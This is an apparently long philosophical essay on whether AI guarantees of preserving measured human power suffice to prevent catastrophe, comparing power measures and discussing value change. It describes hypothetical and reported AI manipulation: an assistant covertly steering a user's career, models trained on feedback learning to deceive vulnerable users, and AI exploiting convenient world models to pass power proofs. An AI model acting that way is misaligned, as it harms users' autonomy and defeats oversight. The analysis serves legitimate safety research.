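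The preference for reliability is also open to dispute. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of attaining whichever of two goals they pursue. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If an AI makes the first goal 90% attainable and the second 10% attainable, the sum rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, a gain of about 0.7 bits. Yet someone who wanted the second goal would not feel more powerful, because their chance of attaining it has fallen from 50% to 10%.

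### What people could do and what they would do

Suppose that a person chooses among four outcomes, any of which might be their goal, and slips 10% of the time, landing on one of the other three at random. A measure that assumes perfect play gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Under the measure proposed by Heitzig and Potham, the person would attain each goal with probability 0.9. With an exponent of 2 and no discounting, each goal contributes 0.81, and the person has log₂(4 × 0.81), about 1.7 bits. (The starting state belongs to no goal here, as in their own comparison with empowerment. Their full definition would count it as a goal already attained and add one to the sum.)

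The difference grows as the person becomes less reliable. The table shows each measure's result when the slips are the person's own. POWER is calculated with random rewards between 0 and 1.

| Measure | Never slips | Slips 10% of the time | Slips 50% of the time | Picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, in bits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| POWER, best possible policy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
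| POWER, the person's own policy | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Individual power with exponent 2, in bits | 2 | 1.70 | 0 | −2 |

Empowerment and standard POWER measure what people could do, while the other two measure what people would succeed in doing, given a model of their behavior. If an AI distracted, exhausted or misinformed a person until they made mistakes half the time, it would not have removed any of their options, so a guarantee about what they could do would still hold. The patient who dies because nobody knows what is in the medicine bottle had access to a cure by the first kind of measure, but very little chance of recovery by the second.

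Empowerment also depends on where the errors come from. If the person chooses perfectly but a faulty control panel sends 10% of choices astray, empowerment falls to about 1.37 bits because the noise is in the channel, while individual power stays at 1.70 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with an exponent of 1 and outcomes as goals, a perfectly rational person's individual power is at least as high as their empowerment. With the faulty panel, that exponent gives individual power of 1.85 bits, which is above the empowerment of about 1.37. The inequality fails for the person who slips, who isn't perfectly rational and whose empowerment remains at 2 bits.

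Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through goal revelation, the number of bits an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If the goals don't overlap, high individual power guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation, and goal revelation can never exceed empowerment. Proving that people can attain their goals therefore also proves that they have some empowerment, but no amount of empowerment proves that they can attain anything. Goal revelation is no safer as a target. In one of their examples, a person has two goals and attains either with 90% probability. If somebody swaps the controls and the person keeps using them as before, the person never gets what they want, but an observer who knows about the swap learns just as much about their goal.

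These examples are designed to make the measures disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared them in more ordinary cases by simulating 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five outcomes, each a possible goal. The average rank correlation between empowerment and the minimum that individual power guarantees was 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They note that their setup favored agreement because it had no irrelevant switches or swapped controls.

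Even the behavioral measures record how often a person would reach a goal *if* they pursued it, so someone who would never consider leaving a cruel employer may still be measured as having full power to leave.

### What it means to preserve power

Preserving power means keeping its measured value from falling below a baseline, and whether an AI has done so can depend on which baseline is used. Suppose a woman has 10 bits of power today, and an untreated illness would reduce this to 6 bits in ten years. An AI system treats her, and she ends up with 8. Compared with the starting state, the AI has failed to preserve her power. Compared with inaction, meaning what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, it has added 2 bits. Now suppose instead that her power would have risen to 12 bits without the AI, and the AI holds it at 10. The AI has preserved her power compared with the starting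 state, but reduced it by 2 bits compared with inaction.

The inaction baseline, in which the AI does nothing, is different from a world without the AI. Suppose a hospital has replaced its night staff with an AI system. If the system does nothing tonight, patients die, so almost anything it does is an improvement on inaction. If the hospital had never installed the system, the night staff would still be there. As people depend more on a machine, the inaction baseline falls and becomes easier for the machine to meet. A world without the AI is a fairer comparison in this case, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on everything people would have built instead.

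Heitzig and Potham mention two possible constraints on their measure of long-term power, which combines the power of many people over time. The measure must either never decrease or never fall below its starting value. The second constraint lets an AI take back any gains people have made since the start. They add that either kind of constraint might be impossible to satisfy. If a flood is about to destroy a town, for instance, people may lose power whatever the AI does, even if it does nothing. A strict constraint then rules out every option, and the designers need a separate rule for what the AI does next.

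Both versions treat human power as a constraint on some other task rather than as a target. An AI with human power as its target tries to increase the measure as far as it can, which creates new dangers. The measure's designers do build an AI that pursues it as a target, but only softly, so the AI favors higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. They soften the pursuit partly because the measure will "almost certainly miss" some important aspects of power.

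A proof also needs a time horizon. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest allowing an action only if the expected long-term result is at least as good as keeping power at its present level forever. With one person and the weighting parameters set to one, each moment counts as −1 if the person has zero bits, −1/2 at one bit and −1/4 at two bits. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the rule would allow the first action of a plan that raises a person from one bit to two for 110 steps and then leaves them with zero forever. At the next step the person has two bits, so the standard is higher and the rule no longer allows the plan to continue. But if the loss is already unavoidable, the rule doesn't allow any other action either. After the fall to zero, keeping the person at zero meets the standard again.

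A fixed baseline would prevent that last result, and a rule against irreversible losses would deal with the rest, but there would be more situations in which no action is allowed. The results of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are also limited to a window of a fixed number of steps, and goals have to be settled within it. "Never enter the room" can count as a goal only if it means "not before the window ends". The results therefore can't guarantee that people will *always* be able to switch a machine off.

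### Counting options and valuing them

Economists faced a version of the measurement problem long before AI researchers did. In *Freedom*, Ryan (2012) describes the task as ranking sets of options by how much freedom of opportunity they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that counting the options is the only way to do this that satisfies three plausible axioms. The first is that any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice. The second is that two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

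A short example shows how these axioms imply the result. Tea alone and walking alone offer equal freedom, so after adding coffee to both, {tea, coffee} and {walking, coffee} are still equal. Coffee alone and swimming alone are also equal, so after adding walking to both, {walking, coffee} and {walking, swimming} are equal. Therefore {tea, coffee} and {walking, swimming} offer equal freedom, and the same reasoning works for any two sets of the same size. Since {tea, milk} offers more freedom than {tea}, adding coffee to both shows that {tea, milk, coffee} offers more than {tea, coffee}, and so any three options offer more freedom than any two. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call simple counting a "naive principle".

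The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom by counting options. He argued that a choice among three dreadful things offers less freedom than a choice among three good ones. If he is right, any ranking of freedom has to consider what people want or have reason to want. Counting also leaves out how similar the options are. By that measure, a person who can travel only in a red car or a blue car has as many options as one who can choose between a car and a train.

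Heitzig and Potham's measure is inspired by Sen's capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, but it is closer to a simple count of attainable outcomes. It depends on how capable people are of reaching goals, not on what those goals are. Three dreadful outcomes that a person can attain for certain therefore score log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits, the same as three wonderful ones. An AI could replace the wonderful outcomes with the dreadful ones without changing the total. POWER has the same property if every state's reward is drawn from the same random distribution.

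An AI that ruined people's good options would usually lower the measure, because it would also damage their health, money and free time, which help with most goals. Exchanges of good options for bad ones that leave the measure unchanged may therefore be rare in practice. But, as with the polluted rivers, an AI working within a constraint has a reason to find such exchanges if they make its task easier.

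The list of goals can distort the count even without an exchange. Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals come in many more variations than others and that some are much broader. If the list has one entry for "see a doctor" and fifty for different sandwiches, an AI could raise the count by closing the clinic and opening a sandwich shop. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. The result then depends on how finely the model's builder chooses to divide the world into states.

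They also mention a compromise, in which the AI gradually learns what people want and gives more weight to the goals they are likely to have. This would answer much of Sen's objection, but it would also make the guarantee depend on the AI's beliefs about human values.

### What a proof could establish

A proof that an AI preserves human power would show roughly that the AI's policy keeps measured power at or above a chosen baseline for a specified time. The result would hold for people pursuing any goal on a specified list, assuming a particular model of the world and of how people behave. The proof could be correct and still fail to protect anyone if one of its terms did not match reality.

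The most doubtful term is the model of human behavior. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which uses an earlier version of the measure, describes people as acting partly out of habit and partly by imperfect calculation. The calculating part assumes that the AI will take the worst action it has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, not for realism. It may well be good engineering, but a proof about people who reason this way does not automatically apply to anyone else. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same point about their own theorem, which holds for the modeled person and applies to the actual one only as far as the model is accurate.

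Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training the world model, or in choosing its level of detail and its goals, could produce "'convenient' but inaccurate world models and goal sets". They call this wishful thinking and are particularly concerned about the model of human behavior. The more the model overestimates people's abilities, the more the AI is allowed to do. For example, suppose the person with four outcomes normally gets a confirmation prompt, which keeps their rate of slips at 10%, and an AI wants to remove the prompt to save time. If the slips would really rise to 20%, the person's power would fall from 1.70 bits to 1.36. But if the AI's model predicts that people will be just as careful without the prompt, the change passes the test and the proof remains valid.

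The AI's predictions can also change what people do, for example when they hear that a system has predicted they will fail. The proofs so far assume that the person, the AI and any observer can all see the complete state of the world, which is never true outside a toy environment.

Engineers could reduce some of this uncertainty by attaching an error bound to the model. If the true chance of attaining each of the four goals is known to be within 0.05 of the predicted 0.9, the person has at least log₂(4 × 0.85²), or about 1.53 bits, and the engineers can guarantee that much. Nobody has yet derived such bounds for models of real people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

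They do offer a check that doesn't depend on predicting behavior. It uses records from after a system went into use to calculate how often people attained the goal they were pursuing and how many goals on the list an average episode satisfied, intended or not. For the person who slips 10% of the time, these figures are 90% and one goal out of four, and the formula shows that outcomes reveal at least 1.37 bits about the person's goal. But the formula also gives a positive result, about 0.4 bits, for a system that always delivers one of the three outcomes the person wasn't pursuing, so an auditor has to check separately that people succeed more often than chance would explain. The auditor also has to know what people were trying to do, and the developers must not train the system on the result, since that would give it an incentive to corrupt the measurement.

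## Could an AI change what people value and leave their options intact?

A goal-agnostic measure of power does not depend on which goals a person actually has, so an AI could replace one of her goals with another without changing her measured power.

Suppose Ruth can choose among four careers: nursing, teaching, carpentry and selling advertising. She would succeed in any of them, so she has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of power. She has wanted to be a nurse since childhood. Her AI assistant, which she talks to most evenings, also recruits for an advertising firm. It mentions exhausted nurses on evenings when she is tired, tells her about well-paid salespeople when the rent is due, and praises her whenever she sounds ambitious. It never lies to her about nursing or interferes with an application. After a year she wants to sell advertising, and she takes a job at the firm. The other three careers are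 still open to her, so she still has 2 bits of power. Her empowerment is also still 2 bits, and her POWER, calculated with random rewards between 0 and 1, is still 0.80.

Whether the AI has harmed her depends on which test we apply. Suppose that a year ago she would have rated life as a nurse 10 out of 10 and life in advertising 2, and she now rates them 3 and 9.

- Could she still become a nurse? Yes, as easily as before, so by this test nothing has happened to her.
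- Will she become a nurse? Almost certainly not. By her old ratings, her working life has gone from a 10 to a 2, a loss of eight points.
- Does she approve of the change by the values she has now? Yes. By her new ratings she has a 9 instead of a 3, a gain of six points, and she may well thank the assistant.

The sufficiency claim relies only on what she could do. Measures that use a model of her behavior don't help, because she would still succeed as often as before *if* she pursued nursing.

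This isn't a catastrophe in Turner's sense either. Ruth's attainable utility is high for both her old goal and her new one, since she could do well at either. If "catastrophe" means grave harm, one change of career is far too small to refute the sufficiency claim, but the same method could cause larger changes. A system might have the job of keeping a whole country satisfied. People who want loving families, interesting work and a say in government are harder to satisfy than people who want only a quiet room and an endless supply of videos. If the system gradually taught everyone to want only the room and the videos, hardly anyone would marry, work or vote, although they still could.

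A defender of the sufficiency claim could deny that this is a harm, because a life goes well when the person living it gets what she wants, and these people do. On that view, though, an AI could cure any misfortune by teaching the victims to like it. I take that as a reason to doubt the view, but the counterexample fails if the view is right.

### Being able to go back and wanting to

Suppose a town puts an AI system in charge of its schools, and residents can dismiss it by majority vote at any time. At first, 70% of them would vote to dismiss it if it dropped history lessons. Over ten years it persuades most of them that history wastes children's time, and then it drops the subject. Only 20% of voters now want history back, but officials would still obey a vote to dismiss the system, and a proof that residents can dismiss it is as valid as it was on the first day.

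If the system had burned down the town's only library, it would have removed an option and lowered measured power. Changing the residents' values leaves the option in place, but the change may last just as long because people will act on their new values. They will elect school boards that agree with them and raise children who have never heard the case for history. The best defense of the sufficiency claim was that people who keep their power can correct their mistakes, but these residents don't think the change is a mistake, even though they could reverse it at the next election.

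The change could also wear off, because values drift and the remaining 20% can keep arguing. The system might have to keep up its influence for decades to make the change last.

Abilities that people don't use tend to decay, and under a power guarantee that decay would count as a loss of power. If Ruth's nursing qualification lapses after five years without practice, she has three careers left, or about 1.58 bits. An AI under a strict guarantee would have to prevent this. It could try to revive her interest in nursing, or it could pay for a refresher course every few years to keep her qualified for a job she will never want.

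None of this is the kind of psychological damage that Turner counts as lost power, which makes people worse at all sorts of goals. A rough way to check for such damage is to give the person a goal unrelated to the influence and see whether she has become worse at achieving it. If the assistant had made Ruth anxious or forgetful, she would be a worse carpenter too, and her power would be lower by any measure that takes her behavior into account. But she reasons as well as she ever did and would be just as good a carpenter.

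False beliefs are harder to classify. If the assistant had convinced her that every nursing school had closed, she would be less likely to become a nurse even if she tried. A measure based on how she would actually behave would therefore show a loss, but a measure based on the best choices available to her would not. Neither would show a loss if the assistant changed only her values. An AI might also mislead people to increase their power, which is a separate problem.

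### When the AI's actions change the person judging them

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a single reward function that never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of world states and A is the set of actions open to the AI. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person might be in, which cover preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to an action and its result. T gives the joint probabilities of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so a single action can change both the world and the person who will judge it.

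In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates the idea of seeing them and scores it at −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores seeing more at +100. If the AI then does nothing, he returns to his original state of mind. No policy is optimal by Bob's scores in both states of mind, so they call the situation normatively ambiguous.

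An AI could try to maximize Bob's score at each moment, as judged by Bob at that moment:

R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + …

If inaction counts as zero, two steps of conspiracy theories give a total reward of −100 + 100 = 0, and three give 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of values and can't return from the second to the first. The AI will change the person's values if it plans far enough ahead and the change would give it more reward per step in the long run than it could ever get otherwise.

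Having the AI plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. An AI that plans a single step ahead would leave Bob alone. But it would also show clickbait to a user who enjoys it now, because it wouldn't consider that the user will trust its recommendations less later. An AI that plans further ahead would consider that loss of trust, but it would also have time to influence people in slower ways.

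The paper compares eight objectives that differ in whose judgment should count. Some of its objections use the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If he became one, he would hate it and score each further step at −10. An AI that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him a poet indefinitely.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
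|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob, given three steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even with one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one; traps Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI's influence | Rules out helping people improve on that development; still traps Derek |
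| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided their values develop as they would have anyway | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Produces clickbait; limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose the values |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

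ParetoUD is the most cautious attempt to allow beneficial influence. Its central condition is that every reachable version of the person must expect to do at least as well under the AI's policy as under inaction, by that version's own standards. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one where switching to another would not make any version better off without making some other version worse off. An assistant that helped Ruth find a cheaper apartment would probably pass. Steering her from nursing to advertising would not, because the Ruth of a year ago would have preferred inaction. For Bob, however, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

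Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they can prove that failures exist but not show how common they would be. They also assume that the AI knows the person's possible values and how each action would change them. In practice it would have to learn both, which is a harder problem. The paper measures influence against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, which is an awkward baseline once people depend on the AI.

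Current methods resemble some of the objectives that permit influence. Recommender systems that learn from clicks are close to maximizing real-time reward. Training a chatbot on human ratings is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them, and flattery or a confident tone can improve the rating.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and others trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users when that earned better feedback. Even when only about 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving normally with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment didn't show how such manipulation would affect real people's values.

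Later work has mostly made the problem more precise. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that once preferences can change, alignment is underdetermined until somebody decides which of the changing preferences should count. It adds that robustness alone makes alignment trivial, much as the vetoes in ParetoUD leave an AI with nothing to do for Bob. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) is more concerned with systems that treat today's preferences as fixed, such as a personalized assistant that targets a user's current preferences and so misses later changes in the user or in society. The paper also describes a feedback loop in which a system's recommendations enter its own training data, making users more alike and serving them less well.

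### How far AI systems have changed people's minds

AI systems can already change opinions better than skilled people can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation in the main experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

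Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours each on paid research and could win cash prizes. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

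The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI provides. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

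Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behavior by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any of it to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the donated share by 6.6 percentage points, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the political experiments rated their opinions a third time, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A small lasting effect could still matter if people talk to an AI every day, but the study doesn't show whether such effects add up.

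People can also change their opinion of a policy without changing their values. Someone who comes to support a new railway after hearing about traffic deaths may still care about the same things as before. The experiments measured attitudes and donations, so they are better evidence that an AI could change Ruth's mind about a fact than that it could change what she wants from life.

For everyday use, the largest study so far is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a group from Anthropic and two other institutions. They used AI classifiers to analyze 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for the potential for three kinds of distortion:

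- Reality distortion, in which a conversation could lead a user to false beliefs. In severe cases the assistant confirmed delusions about persecution or a divine mission.
- Value judgment distortion, in which a user hands moral judgments to the assistant. Typical cases involved asking who was right in a quarrel and accepting a verdict that a partner was "toxic".
- Action distortion, in which a user hands over decisions that depend on values, for example by sending romantic messages that the assistant wrote.

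Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development.

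The researchers found signs that reality distortion had actually occurred, rather than merely being possible, in 0.048% of conversations, and action distortion in 0.018%. Some users ended relationships or lost money because of beliefs the assistant had validated. Others sent messages the assistant had drafted and immediately regretted doing so. In the December sample, the researchers found no case in which a user had demonstrably adopted a distorted value judgment.

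That absence is weak evidence, because the method could detect such a case only if the user recognized the harm within the same conversation. A user whose values the assistant had changed would probably not regret the change. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can lose touch with their values for years without noticing. They also couldn't track users across conversations, their classifiers made mistakes, and they studied only one company's assistant.

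User approval is a poor safeguard. In a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more positive ratings than average. The share of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, though a change in who chose to leave ratings may explain part of the rise. They also tested a model of the kind companies use to score answers during training. On 360 prompts written to elicit distortion, selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of distorting answers much.

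None of these studies shows lasting change in the values of a whole population. In Hackenburg's study, the effect of one conversation mostly faded, and the Claude data can't show what values anyone ended up with. Ruth's year of evening conversations is closer to ordinary use than a single paid chat. To learn how such a year affects people's values, researchers would have to follow users for years and compare them with similar people who don't use an assistant.

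### Is manipulation itself a loss of power?

One could reply that the assistant took power from Ruth by bypassing her judgment, because a person whose judgment somebody else controls has lost power even if every career is still open to her. If so, an AI that left human power intact could not have manipulated her, and the counterexample fails.

Whether that works depends on what losing power means. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three senses of disempowerment. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a flourishing life, for example by finding food, shelter, meaning and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Domination occurs when somebody has illegitimate power over a person. Having power over her means, roughly, being able to get her to do things she wouldn't otherwise do.

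Ruth can still build a good life, and her case does not affect who shapes civilization. An AI that changed the values of a whole electorate would shape civilization, but indirectly, through the people who still cast the votes. In a footnote, Bales treats this as a form of AI power that is not disenfranchisement but raises similar issues.

That leaves domination, which fits Ruth's case well, since the assistant got her to do something she wouldn't otherwise have done. But having power over somebody doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit. The assistant differs from the coach in legitimacy. Bales stays mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, though he suggests that it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or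 without responding to them. Applying this to Ruth brings back the original disagreement, because the assistant acted against her interests by her old ratings but served them by her new ones.

A defender could try to build the reply into the measure by adding Ruth's future values to the list of goals. "Still wants to be a nurse in ten years" would be one outcome, and each of the other careers would have its own. If she can shape her own values reliably, she has 2 bits of power over them. If the assistant can make her want to sell advertising no matter what she does, only one outcome is left and she has 0 bits. This improves the measure, which now registers at least one kind of control over her mind.

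The enlarged measure still gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. Ruth could have stopped talking to the assistant at any time. If her goal had been to keep her old values, she might well have done so, and the measure would then record her power over them as intact. The users in the Claude study were also free to leave, and most of those with signs of value judgment distortion had asked for the assistant's verdict. But if an honest assistant tells Ruth that nursing would ruin her injured back, and she can't go on wanting the job once she knows, the measure may record a loss of power, although the assistant has only told her something true and important. The measure depends on whether she could have avoided an influence, which doesn't determine whether the influence was good or bad.

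Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses judgment doesn't help much either. Hackenburg's AI systems persuaded people with arguments and checkable claims, which is how one appeals to a person's judgment. But the false claims worked about as well as the true ones, and the systems made too many claims for most people to weigh. Whether this bypassed the participants' judgment or overloaded it depends on what one expects of a fair argument.

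Philosophers have discussed a related problem called adaptive preferences, in which people adjust their preferences to fit what they can get. The standard example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster argued that such preferences are not autonomous when they arise through a process the person neither chose nor noticed, and contrasted them with a deliberate effort to change one's own character. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in India who had come to regard violence or malnutrition as normal, and concluded that their satisfaction was a bad guide to whether they were treated justly.

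A power guarantee gives people partial protection, because an AI that can't take options away can't use their absence to change what people want. In the classic cases, such as the fox and the grapes, someone stops wanting an option because it is missing. But the assistant changed Ruth's preference directly and left her options alone. Nussbaum's own remedy doesn't cover that. She proposed that societies guarantee a list of central capabilities, and she deliberately left people free not to use them, so someone with plenty of food may choose to fast. Ruth is in the same position, since she can be a nurse but doesn't want to be.

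Elster's contrast suggests judging a preference change by the process that produced it, and several writers on AI have taken this approach. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), part of a series on value change, argues that human values are malleable. The series then argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and Ammann proposes judging legitimacy by how much self-determination the process involves. If Ruth had asked the assistant to help her take an interest in sales because her father needed money for treatment, she would have ended up with the same job, values and 2 bits of power, but most people would see nothing wrong with the change.

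Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their formal model. They show that changing the story behind an example, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make an influence that seemed objectionable seem desirable. The model therefore doesn't always contain the information needed to judge an influence. Self-determination doesn't settle every case either, because a person can freely sign an agreement that binds her future self, who may freely object to it.

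So the reply can rescue the sufficiency claim, but only by adding a condition. The claim becomes that an AI causes no catastrophe if it leaves people's options intact and influences their values only in acceptable ways. That may well be closer to the truth. But protecting power was appealing because nobody would have to tell the AI what is good, and deciding which influences are acceptable is a judgment of that kind. Engineers would need a standard for manipulation before they could add a constraint against it. They might not need a complete theory of human values, since people can often recognize manipulation without agreeing on how to live.

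### The danger of protecting values from change

Forbidding an AI to influence values at all would avoid the judgment and may seem safer, but useful conversations often influence values. A student who asks whether it is wrong to eat meat and gets an honest account of the arguments may come away with different values. So may someone who talks to a therapy chatbot or reads a novel that an AI recommended.

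Carroll and colleagues imagine a user called Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns what he approves of at the start and then maximizes that. If Charlie initially approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Retraining the chatbot on his later opinions may not help, because its encouragement may have shaped them.

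A rule against any change in values, whoever causes it, would be worse, because it would require an AI to work against human persuaders too. In many countries most men once opposed votes for women, and campaigners spent decades changing their minds. An AI ordered to keep everyone's values fixed would have had to counteract that campaign, and it could have done so without removing any option the men already had.

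Letting values develop as they would have without the AI is more reasonable, but advertising, propaganda and other AI systems would also shape that development. A rule that protects it does not help people resist these influences, and stops an AI from offering them better arguments than they would have heard anyway.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an abstract from a workshop on AI and moral philosophy, therefore states that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. The same issue affects the data used to train AI systems, because people sometimes answer the same moral question differently at different times. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the right response depends on why their answers changed. The system should follow their later answers if they have worked out a more considered view, but it should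 not treat mere fluctuation as moral progress.

Even small requests can raise this difficulty. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Refusing would override her current wish in favor of an earlier one, while obeying would break the promise she asked for. An assistant with a reason to make her easy to satisfy could instead soothe her worries about her health until they no longer bother her. In all three cases, she still has the option of ordering a salad.

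## Could people or other beings suffer gravely while human options stay intact?

An AI can also make a person suffer without changing her values. In an invented example, Ines has an illness that causes severe pain and tablets that stop the pain. She can live in any of eight towns, and in each she can take the tablets or go without, which makes 8 × 2 = 16 outcomes. If she reliably gets whichever outcome she picks, she has log₂ 16, or 4 bits of power.

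Now suppose an AI running the region's factories repurposes the equipment that makes the tablets. Ines will be in pain wherever she lives. She has eight possible outcomes left, or 3 bits, so a guarantee against lowering her power would forbid the plan. But this measure counts the forced suffering only as the loss of one yes-or-no choice. She would also have lost one bit if she had kept her tablets and four of the eight towns had closed to her.

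Bits add up across independent choices, so any new yes-or-no choice replaces the lost bit. For example, the AI could offer to keep her front door painted red or blue, whichever she likes. She would still be in pain for the rest of her life, but she would again have 16 outcomes, or 4 bits.

Because the measure is goal-agnostic, the result doesn't depend on how severe the pain is or whether the AI imposes pain or prevents it. If the AI had put a harmless painkiller in the water supply, so that nobody could be in pain even if they wanted to be, Ines would also have gone from 4 bits to 3.

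The AI could also leave the door unpainted and the tablets on the shelf, and persuade Ines that enduring pain builds character. She stops taking the tablets, but all 16 outcomes are still open to her, so she has 4 bits throughout.

### Pain that disables and pain that doesn't

In practice, severe pain makes people worse at almost everything, and Turner would count that as lost power. Suppose Ines, without her tablets, gets the outcome she is aiming for only 70% of the time. With an exponent of 2 and no discounting, her power falls to log₂(8 × 0.7²), or about 1.97 bits, and a painted door won't make up for that. Torturers also usually have to hold their victims captive, which takes away nearly all their options. A guarantee of human power would therefore rule out most torture as people have practiced it, which is a point in its favor.

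It doesn't rule out suffering that isn't disabling, or suffering whose disabling effects the AI makes up for. A machine that carried out Ines's decisions for her would bring her back to 3 bits without easing her pain. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI that pursues their measure to hesitate before giving someone a dangerous tool, but only because an injury could reduce the person's power later. If the injury would cause only pain, the AI would have no such reason to hesitate.

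People who can't act at all are the hardest case. A patient in the last hours of her life, for example, may be too weak to speak or move. She will die in peace if a nurse gives her morphine and in agony if nobody does. Either way, only one outcome is possible whatever she does, so her power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. An AI that diverted the morphine would not lower her power, though it might slightly lower her family's if they wanted her to have it.

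### An asteroid and endless torture

Two commenters on TurnTrout's post raised objections about suffering. One of them, Andrew Jacob Sauer, compared an asteroid strike with a far worse AI designed to torment people. He pointed out that the strike doesn't ruin all the goals people care about, because it prevents torture and almost everything else that people want *not* to happen. The AI is also bad for the goal of avoiding such things.

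Turner replied that a category can be useful even if its members aren't all equally bad, just as people call many outcomes good without meaning that each is the best possible. That is a fair defense of the definition, but it doesn't do much to show that preserving power is enough. Sauer's two cases both destroy people's ability to get what they want, so a guarantee of human power would rule out both. A world full of people like Ines, who are in pain but have all their bits, isn't a catastrophe in Turner's sense. By measured power, it is also much better than painless extinction, which leaves everyone with no power. Many people would consider extinction the better outcome if the pain were bad enough.

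Turner holds that people can still make things better after something bad has happened elsewhere, and that no past event could partly ruin the universe for them. Martín Soto thought one could, because people object so strongly to extreme suffering and so deeply regret events like the Holocaust.

Soto agreed that past suffering isn't different in kind from the good people can still do, and he thought both count toward the same total. But he argued that the negative part may already be so large that later good can hardly overcome it.

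A made-up calculation shows that Turner and Soto could both be right. Suppose an atrocity subtracts 1,000 from the total value of history, and people can still add 20 a year afterwards, as they could before. Turner's claim is about what people can still achieve, which hasn't changed, while Soto's is about the total, which takes 50 years to return to its earlier level. If the atrocity subtracts 1,000,000 instead, the total takes 50,000 years to return to that level, even though people can still add 20 a year.

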